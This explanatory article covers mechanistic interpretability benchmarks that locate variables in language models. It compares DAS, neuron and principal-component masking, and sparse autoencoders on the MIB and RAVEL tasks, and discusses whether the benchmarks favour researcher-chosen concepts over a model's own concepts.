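# Researcher-specified variables and a language model's own variables in localization benchmarks

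## What does a benchmark for locating variables measure?

A localization benchmark is a standard test for methods that try to find where a language model represents a given piece of information. Researchers choose a variable in advance, such as the country a city belongs to, the grammatical number of a noun, or the carried 1 in a sum. A method then selects part of the model's internal state as the variable's location. To score that choice, the benchmark's code overwrites the selected part and compares the model's new output with the output expected if the variable were there.

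Such tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks produce their outputs. Methods trained on the researcher-specified variable score higher than sparse autoencoders (SAEs, or sparse dictionaries), which are networks that break a model's internal state into many simple parts without human labels. This result is awkward because researchers have put a great deal of work into SAEs. Perhaps SAEs miss what the model computes with, or perhaps the benchmarks give higher scores for agreement with human concepts, which the model may not compute with at all.

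Mueller, Geiger and colleagues introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in *MIB* (2025). It covers four open-weight language models, from the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 8B, and its tasks include indirect objects, multiple-choice questions, two-digit arithmetic and facts about cities. The city questions come from an older benchmark, *RAVEL* (2024), by Huang, Wu and colleagues.

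### Activations and features

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama2-7B, the model that Huang and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers.

The residual stream is the running total of activations passed from layer to layer, and every layer adds its results to it. A layer's results can reach later layers only through this stream, so it is a convenient place to search for variables. For a question about a city, researchers usually search at the last token of the city's name, where the model has probably gathered most of the information about the city that it will use.

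In this literature, a neuron is one of the numbers in an activation. Huang and colleagues start from the older view that a single neuron helps represent several concepts at once, and that each concept is spread over many neurons. On that view, a better unit is a direction, which is a fixed set of weights over all the neurons. To measure how much of a direction an activation contains, one projects the activation onto it by multiplying each neuron by its weight and adding the results. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) points out that methods as different as principal component analysis, SAEs and the supervised method DAS all produce linear features of this kind.

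Mueller and colleagues take no position on what the right unit is. They require each method to supply a featurizer, which is an invertible map $\mathcal{F}$ that rewrites an activation in new coordinates, and a list of the coordinates assigned to the variable. The most trivial featurizer leaves the activation unchanged, and the simplest interesting one rotates the axes. An entry to the public leaderboard consists of the featurizer, its inverse and the list of chosen coordinates, as Arad, Belinkov and colleagues explain in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

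### Causal models and swaps

The benchmark uses a causal model to predict what should happen after an edit. A causal model is a small hand-written program with named variables, each computed from others by a stated rule. In the causal model for two-digit addition, the carry depends on the two ones digits, and the tens part of the answer depends on the two tens digits and the carry.

When the program adds 17 and 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the output is 42. When it adds 30 and 47, the carry is 0. If we run the program on 17 + 25 again but set the carry to its value from 30 + 47, the output is 32. This wrong answer is useful because few other edits would produce it.

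The matching edit in the language model takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on the second input, 30 + 47, and record its activation at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on the base input, 17 + 25, as far as the same layer.
3. Rewrite both activations with the featurizer, overwrite the chosen coordinates of the base activation with the recorded ones, and map the result back.
4. Let the rest of the computation run and read the output.

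This is an interchange intervention. Many papers call it "activation patching", a broader term that also covers edits with noise or constants. An interchange intervention has the advantage of giving each edited part a value that the part takes on some input. If the language model now outputs 32, that is one piece of evidence that the chosen coordinates function as the carry.

One piece of evidence is not much, so the benchmark repeats the exercise over a set $\mathcal{D}$ of input pairs $(b, c)$, where $b$ is the base and $c$ the second input. Write $\mathcal{H}$ for the causal model, $X$ for the named variable, $\mathcal{N}$ for the language model and $\Pi_X$ for the coordinates that the method assigned to $X$. Interchange intervention accuracy is then

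$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(b,c)\in\mathcal{D}} \left[\,\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow \mathrm{Get}(\mathcal{H}(c),X)}(b) \;=\; \mathcal{N}_{\Pi_X\leftarrow \mathrm{Get}(\mathcal{N}(c),\Pi_X)}(b)\,\right]$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they differ. Inside it, the left side is the causal model's output on $b$, with $X$ set to the value it has on $c$. The right side is the language model's output on $b$, with the coordinates $\Pi_X$ set to the values they have on $c$. (*MIB* gives the formula as a sum in its main text but defines the score as a proportion in its appendix, so the formula here includes the division.) The indirect-object task instead uses a squared error on the model's output scores.

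A causal model that scored 100% on every possible intervention would be an exact summary of the network, in the sense that Geiger, Wu and colleagues defined in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). They do not expect a perfect score for networks that do complicated real-world tasks, and they treat any lower score as a degree of approximation.

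Two details affect how to read the score. Mueller and colleagues drop every pair on which the language model gets the unedited prompts wrong. This removes a fair amount of data from the city questions, since Gemma-2 2B answers 70.5% correctly and Llama-3.1 8B 66.5%. They also try a few hand-picked token positions at each layer, keep the one with the highest score, and report both the average score across layers and the best layer's score.

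### Paris with Tokyo's country

The causal model for cities extracts the city and the queried attribute from a prompt. It looks up three variables for the city: country, continent and language. Then it outputs the one that was queried.

Suppose a method identifies a candidate for the country variable. The base prompts are about Paris, and the second input is a sentence about Tokyo that contains no question, such as "Tokyo is a large city." Setting the country variable to Japan changes the causal model's answer to exactly one question.

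| Question about Paris | Answer before the swap | Causal model with country set to Japan | Language model if everything about Tokyo came across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which country is it in? | France | Japan | Japan |
| Which continent is it on? | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| What do people there speak? | French | French | Japanese |

The last column shows an idealized case in which the swapped activation contains everything the model uses about the city. The model gets the country question right and the other two wrong, because the swap also changes the language and the continent. A method passes only if it changes the country and keeps "French" as the language.

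Mueller and colleagues balance the base prompts so that half of them ask for the attribute under test. Suppose that attribute is country, and four pairs contain two questions about the country, one about the continent and one about the language. Swapping the whole activation gets both country questions right and the other two wrong, for an accuracy of 50%. Swapping nothing gets the country questions wrong and the other two right, which is also 50%. A swap that changes the country but also changes the language gets 75%. A method that finds nothing can therefore score about 50% on this task, and the benchmark's whole-activation baseline does score close to that.

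Huang and colleagues score the two halves of the test separately. Their Cause score is the share of questions about the target attribute whose answer changes to the second city's. Their Iso score (for "isolation") is the share of questions about other attributes whose answer does not change, averaged over those attributes. The final score is the mean of the two. In the idealized case, swapping everything gives a Cause of 1 and an Iso of 0. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, adopts this evaluation and uses the same example, in which the edited model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

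The causal model allows the odd result that Paris is in Japan and in Europe, because it has no arrow from country to continent and each attribute depends directly on the city. Whether a language model also separates them this way is an empirical question, and Huang and colleagues say that full separation may be impossible for some pairs of attributes.

### Where the labels enter

All the methods undergo the same test, but they use labels to very different extents in preparing for it. A label is the causal model's output after an intervention, such as "Japan" for the country question in the example above or "French" for the language question. Labels come from the hand-written program and a table of facts, never from inspecting the language model.

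The simplest baseline, **full vector**, uses the identity featurizer to swap the entire activation, so it has no parameters to train. Labels still have a small effect because the scores determine which token position is best, as they do for the other methods.

**Distributed alignment search (DAS).** Here the labels shape the coordinates themselves. The researcher fixes a layer, a token position and a number $k$, and starts from $k$ random directions at right angles to one another. Training then goes through pairs of inputs. For each pair, the code rotates both activations, swaps the part that lies along the $k$ directions, rotates back and lets the language model finish, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) lays out. In symbols, if the rows of the matrix $W$ are the $k$ directions, and $x_b$ and $x_c$ are the activations on the base and the second input, the edited activation is

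$$x_{\text{new}} = (I - W^\top W)\,x_b + W^\top W\,x_c$$

The first term keeps the part of $x_b$ outside the subspace, and the second adds the part of $x_c$ inside it. A cross-entropy loss compares the language model's output with the label, and gradient descent adjusts only the $k$ directions, slightly at each step, to reduce this loss. The language model and the causal model stay frozen.

The DAS training objective is a smooth version of the benchmark's score, computed on training pairs instead of test pairs. Mueller and colleagues set the subspace dimension $k$ to 16 for the carry and to an eighth of the residual stream's dimension for the city attributes, and train on roughly 30,000 examples in each case. The original DAS trains only on cases where the answer should change. Huang and colleagues add a multi-task version whose loss also covers cases where the answer should stay the same,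 so training also optimizes for isolation.

**Desiderata-based masking (DBM).** This method, which some papers call differential binary masking, takes a set of coordinates as given and learns only which of them to swap. Each coordinate gets a number $m_i$ between 0 and 1, and the edited activation, in those coordinates, is a blend:

$$f_{\text{new}} = (1 - m)\circ f_b + m\circ f_c$$

where $f_b$ and $f_c$ are the rewritten activations on the two inputs, and $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. The loss is again the mismatch with the causal model's output. As training goes on, a "temperature" setting falls and pushes every $m_i$ towards 0 or 1, so that the blend ends up as a plain list of coordinates to swap and coordinates to leave alone.

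The coordinates can be individual neurons, principal components, or the entries of a sparse dictionary. Principal components are the directions along which a sample of activations varies most, and an algorithm computes them without any labels. *MIB* includes all three kinds, and a new label-free featurizer can be tested in the same way. For example, *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies DBM to the components of its own method, MFA, to match how the benchmark treats SAEs.

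When people call the SAE entry in this benchmark "unsupervised", they mean the dictionary, since selecting features from it uses the same labels as DAS. The methods differ in how many values they tune using those labels. For a 4,096-number activation and $k = 512$, one of the sizes Huang and colleagues tried, DAS tunes about two million weights (somewhat fewer in effect, because the directions must stay at right angles), while DBM on the neurons of that activation tunes 4,096.

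The consequences show up in a network small enough to check by hand, which Geiger and colleagues use as their running example. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

$$H_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad H_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

and the output is "true" when $H_1 + H_2$ exceeds 1.8. The causal model has one variable for each input and outputs "true" when both variables are true. Where does the network keep the first variable?

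The first neuron looks like a good guess for the first variable's location, but swapping in its value from another input can give a different output from the causal model's. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the second input. The causal model takes its first variable from the second input and keeps its second variable from the base. Both are true, and the model outputs "true". In the network, $H_1$ takes the value 0.60 from the second input and $H_2$ stays at 0.94. Their sum, 1.54, is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false".

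There are sixteen ordered pairs of inputs, and DBM on two neurons has four possible masks. Working through all of them with these weights gives the following:

| What the intervention swaps | Pairs on which the outputs agree |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 of 16 |
| First neuron | 15 of 16 |
| Second neuron | 11 of 16 |
| Both neurons | 12 of 16 |
| First coordinate after undoing the 20-degree rotation | 16 of 16 |

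No choice of neurons is perfect, even though the network represents the variable perfectly. DAS can find the rotation because it trains a rotation of the axes. DBM uses the axes it is given, so its best result depends on whether a person or an earlier algorithm has supplied good ones. The table also shows that doing nothing scores 75% here, against 50% on the balanced city questions, so raw accuracy is hard to interpret without the scores of trivial swaps on the same pairs.

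**Sparse autoencoders.** The hope behind an SAE is to supply good axes without being told what to look for. In its basic form, as Karvonen and colleagues set it out, it turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$ and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D z + b_D$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_D$ is its direction. Training minimizes

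$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes the sum of the latents' values, which drives most of them to zero on any one activation, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. Newer designs change the network, the activation function or the penalty, for instance by keeping only a fixed number of the largest latents, but they are still trained to rebuild the activation from few parts. The training data are activations from ordinary text, and the loss includes no researcher-specified variables such as country, language or carry.

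*MIB* does not train its own dictionaries. It uses two public collections, GemmaScope and LlamaScope, and runs DBM over their latents. Because a dictionary never rebuilds an activation exactly, the benchmark adds the base input's reconstruction error back in after the swap. Writing $S$ for the set of latents that the mask selects and $d_i$ for the direction of latent $i$, the edited activation works out as

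$$x_{\text{new}} = x_b + \sum_{i\in S}\left(z_i(c) - z_i(b)\right) d_i$$

The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct keeps its base value no matter which latents the mask selects. Even swapping every latent is therefore a weaker edit than swapping the full vector. If some of the information about a city's country is in the unreconstructed part, no mask can change that information.

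The older *RAVEL* results used a different method, which matters when comparing numbers across papers. *RAVEL* trained its own SAE for each type of entity, with 16,384 latents, on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences that mention such entities. It then chose latents with a linear classifier that predicts the attribute from the latents' values. The classifier learns from attribute labels (this city is in Japan), not from the outcomes of interventions, so it picks latents that correlate with the country whether or not swapping them changes any answer. *MIB* and *SAEBench* train the selection on the interventions themselves, which makes the comparison with DAS fairer.

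### What the benchmark's authors settle first

A localization benchmark starts after researchers have chosen which variables to look for. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether interpretability has unique answers, calls this approach "what-then-where" because researchers first propose an algorithm, then search the model's activations for parts that correspond to it.

Researchers first choose which variables to name. For multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues chose the position of the right answer and its letter; for addition, the carry; for cities, country, continent and language. The variable $X$ is part of the accuracy formula, so a method gets no credit for finding some other quantity that the model relies on. We also can't tell from a low score whether the method missed the variable or the model lacks it. Every method did poorly on the carry, and Mueller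 and colleagues suggest that the models may contain no such variable, or may hold it in a form that linear features cannot capture.

Researchers must then decide how the variables depend on one another. Correct answers don't determine this choice, because many causal models produce the same answers. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects are either both equal or both unequal, and compared three causal models that all solve the task without error. The first computes whether each pair is equal, the second does so only for the left pair, and the third stores the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. With DAS, their best accuracies were 100%, 99% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%. The score can therefore reject a causal model that fits the behaviour perfectly, as it clearly did with the third. But it can rank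 only the causal models that researchers propose. *MIB* mostly uses causal models with some support in earlier work, and acknowledges that its method assumes the network contains such a model, which may not be true in the exact form specified.

Finally, the choice of input pairs can decide the result. For addition, Mueller and colleagues built one set of pairs that change whether there is a carry while holding much of the rest of the sum fixed. On those pairs, swaps in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B seemed to show the carry at the last token. But the tens digit of the answer changes whenever the carry does in those pairs, and the researchers think the swaps were probably moving that digit. They report that the search for the carry failed completely when they drew the pairs at random, which breaks the link between the carry and the answer.

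## How far do sparse dictionaries trail supervised methods?

Mueller and colleagues tested SAE latents on two models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Leaving aside the carry, which every method had trouble locating, they published 14 scores for latents: eight for multiple-choice questions (two variables, two sets of questions, two models) and six for cities (three attributes, two models). DAS scores higher than the latents in all 14 cases, by about 15 points on average. DAS's training explains only part of this lead, because individual neurons also do better than latents when DBM selects among them with the same labels.

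These figures are averages over a model's layers. A variable may be present in only a few layers, so a low average can reflect the model rather than the method. The best layer's score shows whether a method can find the variable in any layer. On that measure, DAS leads by about 12 points on average, with a range of 1 to 28. Below, the best layer's score is in brackets after the layer average.

### Multiple-choice questions

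The questions in the simpler set ask for a color that the prompt states. In an example from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), the prompt says that coconuts are brown, asks for their color and lists four colors under the labels X, C, P and A. Brown is second, so the right answer is C. Suppose a second question has the labels K, B, Q and D, and its fourth option is right. If a method changes only the answer position to match the second question, the model should pick the fourth label of the coconut question, which is A. If it changes only the answer letter, the model should output D.

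| Variable and model | Random directions | Whole activation | Neurons (DBM) | Principal components (DBM) | SAE latents (DBM) | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 33 (33) | 44 (77) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 77 (93) |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 33 (33) | 46 (68) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Answer letter, Gemma-2 | 19 (28) | 61 (100) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 95 (97) |
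| Answer letter, Llama-3.1 | 16 (31) | 77 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 94 (100) |

The scores for random directions come from Muratore and Mathis, who swapped an arbitrary subspace of the same size as the one DAS uses. The other scores come from Mueller and colleagues.

The benchmark averages answer-position scores over three kinds of prompt pair: the two prompts differ in the answer's position, in the labels, or in both. When only the labels differ, the position is the same in both prompts, so the right result is no change. A swap that does nothing therefore scores 33% overall. On Gemma-2, DAS at its best layer closes about 90% of the gap between 33% and a perfect score, and latents close about half.

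At the best layer, swapping latents also does worse on answer position than swapping the whole activation, by 12 points on Gemma-2 and 3 on Llama-3.1. Even if DBM selected every latent, the latent swap couldn't move whatever the dictionary fails to rebuild, which may include some of the information about position. DBM may also have selected a poor set of latents, and the published scores don't separate these two possible causes.

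At the best layer, latents nearly match DAS on the answer letter. On Llama-3.1, they reach 99% and DAS reaches 100%. But swapping the whole activation also gets 100%, without any search for coordinates. Late in the network, the activation at the last token determines the next word, so copying all of it copies the letter. The average across layers is more informative here, and DAS's average is higher by 22 points on Gemma-2 and 14 on Llama-3.1.

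The second set of questions, from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, covers school science, and the model has to know the answer. For answer position, latents score 54 (70) on Gemma-2 and 55 (67) on Llama-3.1, while DAS scores 76 (88) and 74 (84).

The science questions help test whether latents trail neurons because of too little training data. DBM has to select from many more latents than neurons, and Arad and colleagues count only 110 training examples for the color questions, which may be too few. The science questions have 2,251, about twenty times as many, yet latents still trail neurons on answer position by 9 points on Gemma-2 and 14 on Llama-3.1, compared with 12 and 8 on the color questions. The two sets differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean test. Principal components, which also don't use labels, score 72 (83) on the science questions with Llama-3.1, almost as high as DAS.

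All of these results come from single runs. Muratore and Mathis repeated their own method three times at one layer and found a spread of 0.9 points. Their test on Gemma-2's color questions had 122 usable pairs, so each pair accounts for about 0.8 points. Differences of a point or two therefore mean little, but the best-layer gap of 19 points between neurons and latents on that model is much too large to be noise of this kind.

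### Country, continent and language

On the city questions, even an ineffective swap scores about 50% or more.

| Attribute and model | Random directions | Whole activation | Neurons (DBM) | Principal components (DBM) | SAE latents (DBM) | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country, Gemma-2 | 50 (51) | 49 (57) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 57 (67) |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 51 (51) | 47 (53) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 58 (64) |
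| Continent, Gemma-2 | 61 (62) | 48 (62) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 75 (85) |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 62 (62) | 53 (62) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 75 (83) |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 55 (55) | 45 (56) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 62 (70) |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 56 (57) | 47 (57) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 63 (70) |

Random directions do best on continent, probably because the two cities in a pair are often on the same continent, so the old answer happens to be correct.

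For country and language, the latents' layer averages are 1 or 2 points below the random scores on both models. A method can score below random if its swap changes answers that should stay the same and rarely produces the new answer when one is needed. For continent, the latents are 2 or 3 points above random. DAS is 7 points above random for country and language, and 13 or 14 points above for continent.

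Latents do somewhat better at their best layer, where they beat random directions by 10 points for continent and by up to 6 for the other attributes, though they don't beat random directions for language on Llama-3.1. DAS beats random directions by 13 to 23 points.

DAS leads latents by 8 to 11 points on cities and by 14 to 26 on the multiple-choice questions. The gap is smaller on cities because DAS does worse there, not because latents do better. Even DAS is far from isolating a city's country from its language and continent.

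### Latents and neurons

DBM selects neurons and latents with the same labels and the same loss. Averaged over layers, neurons score higher than latents in all 14 comparisons. At the best layer, neurons score higher in 12, and latents score one point higher in the other two, continent and language on Gemma-2.

Across the 14 layer averages, DAS beats neurons by about 8 points, and neurons beat latents by about 7. Nearly half of the gap between DAS and dictionaries is therefore the gap between neurons and latents. That part is hard to attribute to DAS's use of labels, since neither neurons nor latents come with labels. Neurons do have an advantage over latents, because they include everything in the activation.

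Latents do better against principal components, outperforming them in 9 of the 14 averages, including all six city scores. They do worse than principal components on all four scores for science questions.

### Later entries

The gap widened in the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a public competition on the same benchmark. In the part on locating variables, one team entered two methods that extend DAS. The simpler one passes the features through a tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The other also mixes the features with a small neural network during training.

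Arad and colleagues report that on Llama-3.1, the simpler method scored 84 (89) for continent, 70 (79) for country and 72 (79) for language. It beats the original DAS by 9 to 12 points on the layer average, and it leads latents by 20 points for country, compared with 8 for DAS. The team submitted no city scores for Gemma-2, and nobody submitted a dictionary. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible featurizer may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, so part of the improvement may not reflect the model.

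Muratore and Mathis changed where the training labels come from. Their method, PSI, trains a subspace by swapping it between prompts, as DAS does, but it doesn't need a causal model that computes the answers. The researcher lists the possible answers and gives a rule for which one a swap should produce. For answer position, the possible answers are the prompt's own four labels, and the rule is that the edited model should favor the position the unedited model favored on the second prompt. The training target is the probabilities the unedited model gives to the four positions on that second prompt.

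On the color questions, PSI scores 76 (92) for answer position on Gemma-2 and 80 (91) on Llama-3.1. These scores are about level with DAS and, on the layer average, more than 20 points above latents. PSI had more training data and more updates than the published DAS, so Muratore and Mathis also retrained DAS with the same amount of data and number of updates as PSI at one layer of Gemma-2. The retrained DAS scored 91.7%, and three versions of PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%.

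DAS's lead over latents on this variable therefore doesn't depend on answers from a hand-written algorithm. It may still depend on the researcher's choice of variable, since with PSI a researcher still has to decide that the answer's position is what matters. PSI does less well on cities, where it trails DAS on all six scores. For continent, the model's most probable answer from PSI's list is right on only 43.8% of prompts, so the targets are poor.

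Muratore and Mathis trained some subspaces on the right answers to science questions and others on Gemma-2's own probabilities, then swapped each subspace from one question into another. On 111 test pairs where Gemma-2 had answered the second question wrongly, the edited model reproduced that wrong answer 85.9% of the time with the subspace trained on Gemma-2's probabilities and 72.1% of the time with the one trained on right answers. The benchmark's score excludes questions that the model gets wrong, so it doesn't measure this difference. On that score, the subspace trained on right answers is slightly ahead, at 71.5% against 70.0%, but the gap is about the size of the spread between runs.

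A newer result, from MFA in *From Directions to Regions*, narrows the gap without supervised directions. MFA describes activations as regions, each with a center and a few directions along which activations in that region vary. It is trained without labels, and DBM then selects among the centers and directions. The table compares MFA with the best-layer scores of latents and DAS.

| Variable and model | SAE latents | MFA | DAS |
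|---|---|---|---|
| Continent, Gemma-2 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Continent, Llama-3.1 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Country, Gemma-2 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Country, Llama-3.1 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Language, Gemma-2 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Language, Llama-3.1 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Answer position, Gemma-2 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Answer position, Llama-3.1 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

MFA scores higher than latents in every row and higher than DAS on continent. On Llama-3.1, it also closes most of the gap between latents and DAS for country and language, but only about a fifth of the gap for answer position. MFA's city scores come almost entirely from the centers. When the researchers let DBM choose only among centers on Gemma-2, the city scores barely changed, while the score for answer position fell from 80% to 39%.

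The comparison favors MFA. The researchers trained MFA on the benchmark's own training prompts but took the SAE scores from Mueller and colleagues, who used general-purpose dictionaries from GemmaScope and LlamaScope. They did not train an SAE on the same prompts. The result therefore shows that label-free coordinates can come close to DAS on some variables, but not how much of MFA's improvement over the SAEs comes from using regions and how much from the training data.

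### Probing and steering

Dictionaries have also done poorly on tests with no causal model. In probing, for example, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to read a property from activations. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on SAE latents with ordinary probes on 113 datasets. The SAE probes performed better on some datasets, but adding them to the ordinary probes did not consistently improve results.

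Muratore and Mathis point out that a successful probe shows only that a property is present in an activation, and that a causal claim requires evidence that the network uses it. Latents that do badly in probing could therefore still be the parts that drive the model's output.

Steering does test causes. A researcher pushes an activation in some direction while the model writes, then checks whether the text changes as intended. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a large steering benchmark around ordinary instructions, such as a request for a poem, and target concepts, such as baseball. A judge model rates each text 0, 1 or 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$:

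$$\frac{3}{1/r_1 + 1/r_2 + 1/r_3}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero, so a latent that fills the text with references to baseball but ruins the grammar scores zero.

Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines beat SAEs and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked much better than any other method. *From Directions to Regions* reports that, in a similar test on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, prompting and a supervised method that trains one direction per concept beat every unsupervised method. MFA's centers did better than SAE latents in most settings, and on Gemma-2 they roughly doubled the median score.

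Steering is a looser test than an interchange intervention. It doesn't take a natural value from a second input, and the researcher chooses how strongly to steer. Unlike the city questions, it doesn't test whether related facts stay fixed. Like the localization benchmark, it uses concepts that people have named.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that bad descriptions of the latents lowered the SAE scores in this benchmark. For the original test, a language model wrote each description from texts on which the latent was active. Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that users put on their Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". They measured how well each latent's activity predicted each tag and kept the 50 best matches that passed two filters. With these labels, steering the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 with latents worked about as well as LoRA, a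 common fine-tuning method, on several forums, but not as well as prompting.

This rebuttal is only partly relevant to localization. Jørgensen and Hansen started with the dictionary and kept the concepts for which it had a good latent, while in a localization benchmark the concept is chosen first and a missing latent counts as a failure. They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues used one strength for all. Jørgensen and Hansen's result is good evidence that some latents have the effects their labels suggest, but it doesn't show how often a dictionary has a latent for a concept chosen in advance.

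### Choosing latents by their effects

Researchers may also get weak steering because they pick the wrong latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, give each latent two scores, both based on the words that its direction would promote if fed directly into the model's output layer. The input score measures how well those words match the texts on which the latent is active, and the output score measures how well they match the latent's effect on the model's output. Latents with high output scores steered much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. The tests covered only Gemma-2 models and used one latent at a time.

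*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) makes the same distinction more generally, noting that researchers usually find latents by observing when they are active but then use them to intervene, and that a strong association need not mean a large effect. However, Jørgensen and Hansen used the output score as one of their filters, and dropping it made only a modest difference.

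Better selection of this kind probably can't raise the localization scores much, because DBM already chooses latents by what happens when it swaps them. A dictionary sometimes splits one concept among several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that taking only the latents with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal for steering, and suggests adding split latents that point in similar directions. DBM can already select as many latents as reduce its loss, including split ones, and it still does worse with latents than with neurons.

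## What is the argument that the benchmarks are biased, and what are a model's own variables?

The argument that localization benchmarks are biased against sparse dictionaries has four premises:

1. Researchers choose the variables that a localization benchmark tests.
2. A language model may compute with other variables.
3. Sparse dictionaries capture those other variables, because their training uses no human labels.
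4. The score penalizes a method whose coordinates don't match the researchers' variables.

If all four are true, a dictionary can score badly because it describes the model well, while DAS scores well because its training includes the variable under test. Different researchers have defended different parts of this argument, and some parts have much better evidence than others.

### The researchers' choice

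Nobody disputes that researchers choose the variables. Mueller and colleagues say in a footnote that a language model's concepts may not relate to those a person would use on the same task. They also conclude only that the results challenge the usefulness of SAEs for "known causal variables".

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) had already acknowledged this risk in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They compared SAEs with dictionaries they built from labeled attributes of a sentence, such as the name of the person who receives a gift. They warned that the comparison could overlook useful dictionaries that don't fit this "human-chosen ontology", a list of attributes that people drew up. To limit the risk, they designed tests that assume little about which concepts a dictionary contains.

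They also defended the choice, arguing that people pick attributes like the recipient's name because they want to understand and control them. Someone who wants to change the name a model is about to write needs a way to edit that name, whatever else the model computes with. For that purpose, DAS's lead is a real advantage, and it hardly matters whether the variable is the researcher's or the model's own. The charge of bias applies only when people use the scores to measure how well a method describes the model.

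### Machine concepts and human words

Mueller and colleagues cite a position paper for the claim that a model may compute with other variables. In that paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for the concepts that machines use. They picture human and machine concepts as two partly overlapping sets, and they expect that even the concepts that seem to belong to both would differ on careful inspection.

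They say that this difference is a premise, so the footnote in the benchmark paper refers to an assumption, not a finding. Their examples come mostly from board games. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players found very surprising, move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol. The program may have relied on a general pattern that no human had thought of, but nobody has identified one. The evidence from chess is firmer. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the program AlphaZero that were new to human players, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

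These programs play better than any human, so they must have something that people lack, but that doesn't show that a language model needs unfamiliar concepts to say which country Paris is in. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and model concepts to widen as models become superhuman. They give this as their reply to the view that larger models will end up with human concepts on their own.

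Part of their case also applies to concepts with familiar names. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose value correlated fairly well with the sentiment of a text, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new label, such as sentiment with a subscript M for "machine", because the ordinary word encourages people to assume that the unit matches human sentiment everywhere, when they have checked it only on certain texts. The same caution applies to a subspace that DAS trains for "country". A high score shows that swapping the subspace has the predicted effect on the tested pairs of cities, but the label "country" suggests that the subspace matches the concept beyond those pairs.

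One objection is that existing words are enough, because people can describe any new concept by combining old ones. Hewitt and colleagues partly agree. They allow that any machine concept may have a description, possibly a long and awkward one, but they say a short word is still needed because people can reuse it and combine it with others. In localization, if a variable has a description but no name, researchers could write it into a causal model and test it like any other, though it would be hard to think of.

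The same group later measured a difference in vocabulary in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025). They added an invented word for a kind of answer to a small Gemma model and trained only the vector that represents the word. After training, the model gave a single sentence when asked for an answer of that kind. They then asked it for synonyms of the word, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked the unmodified model to "give me a lack answer", its average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The median fell from 37 sentences to 4 in Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the invented word.

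They call such words machine-only synonyms. The effect is odd and, in this case, large, but it concerns how a model responds to an English word, and the result, a short answer, is an ordinary human concept. The experiment therefore shows that models can attach unexpected meanings to words, but it does not show whether they compute with variables that people would find unfamiliar.

### Known and unknown concepts

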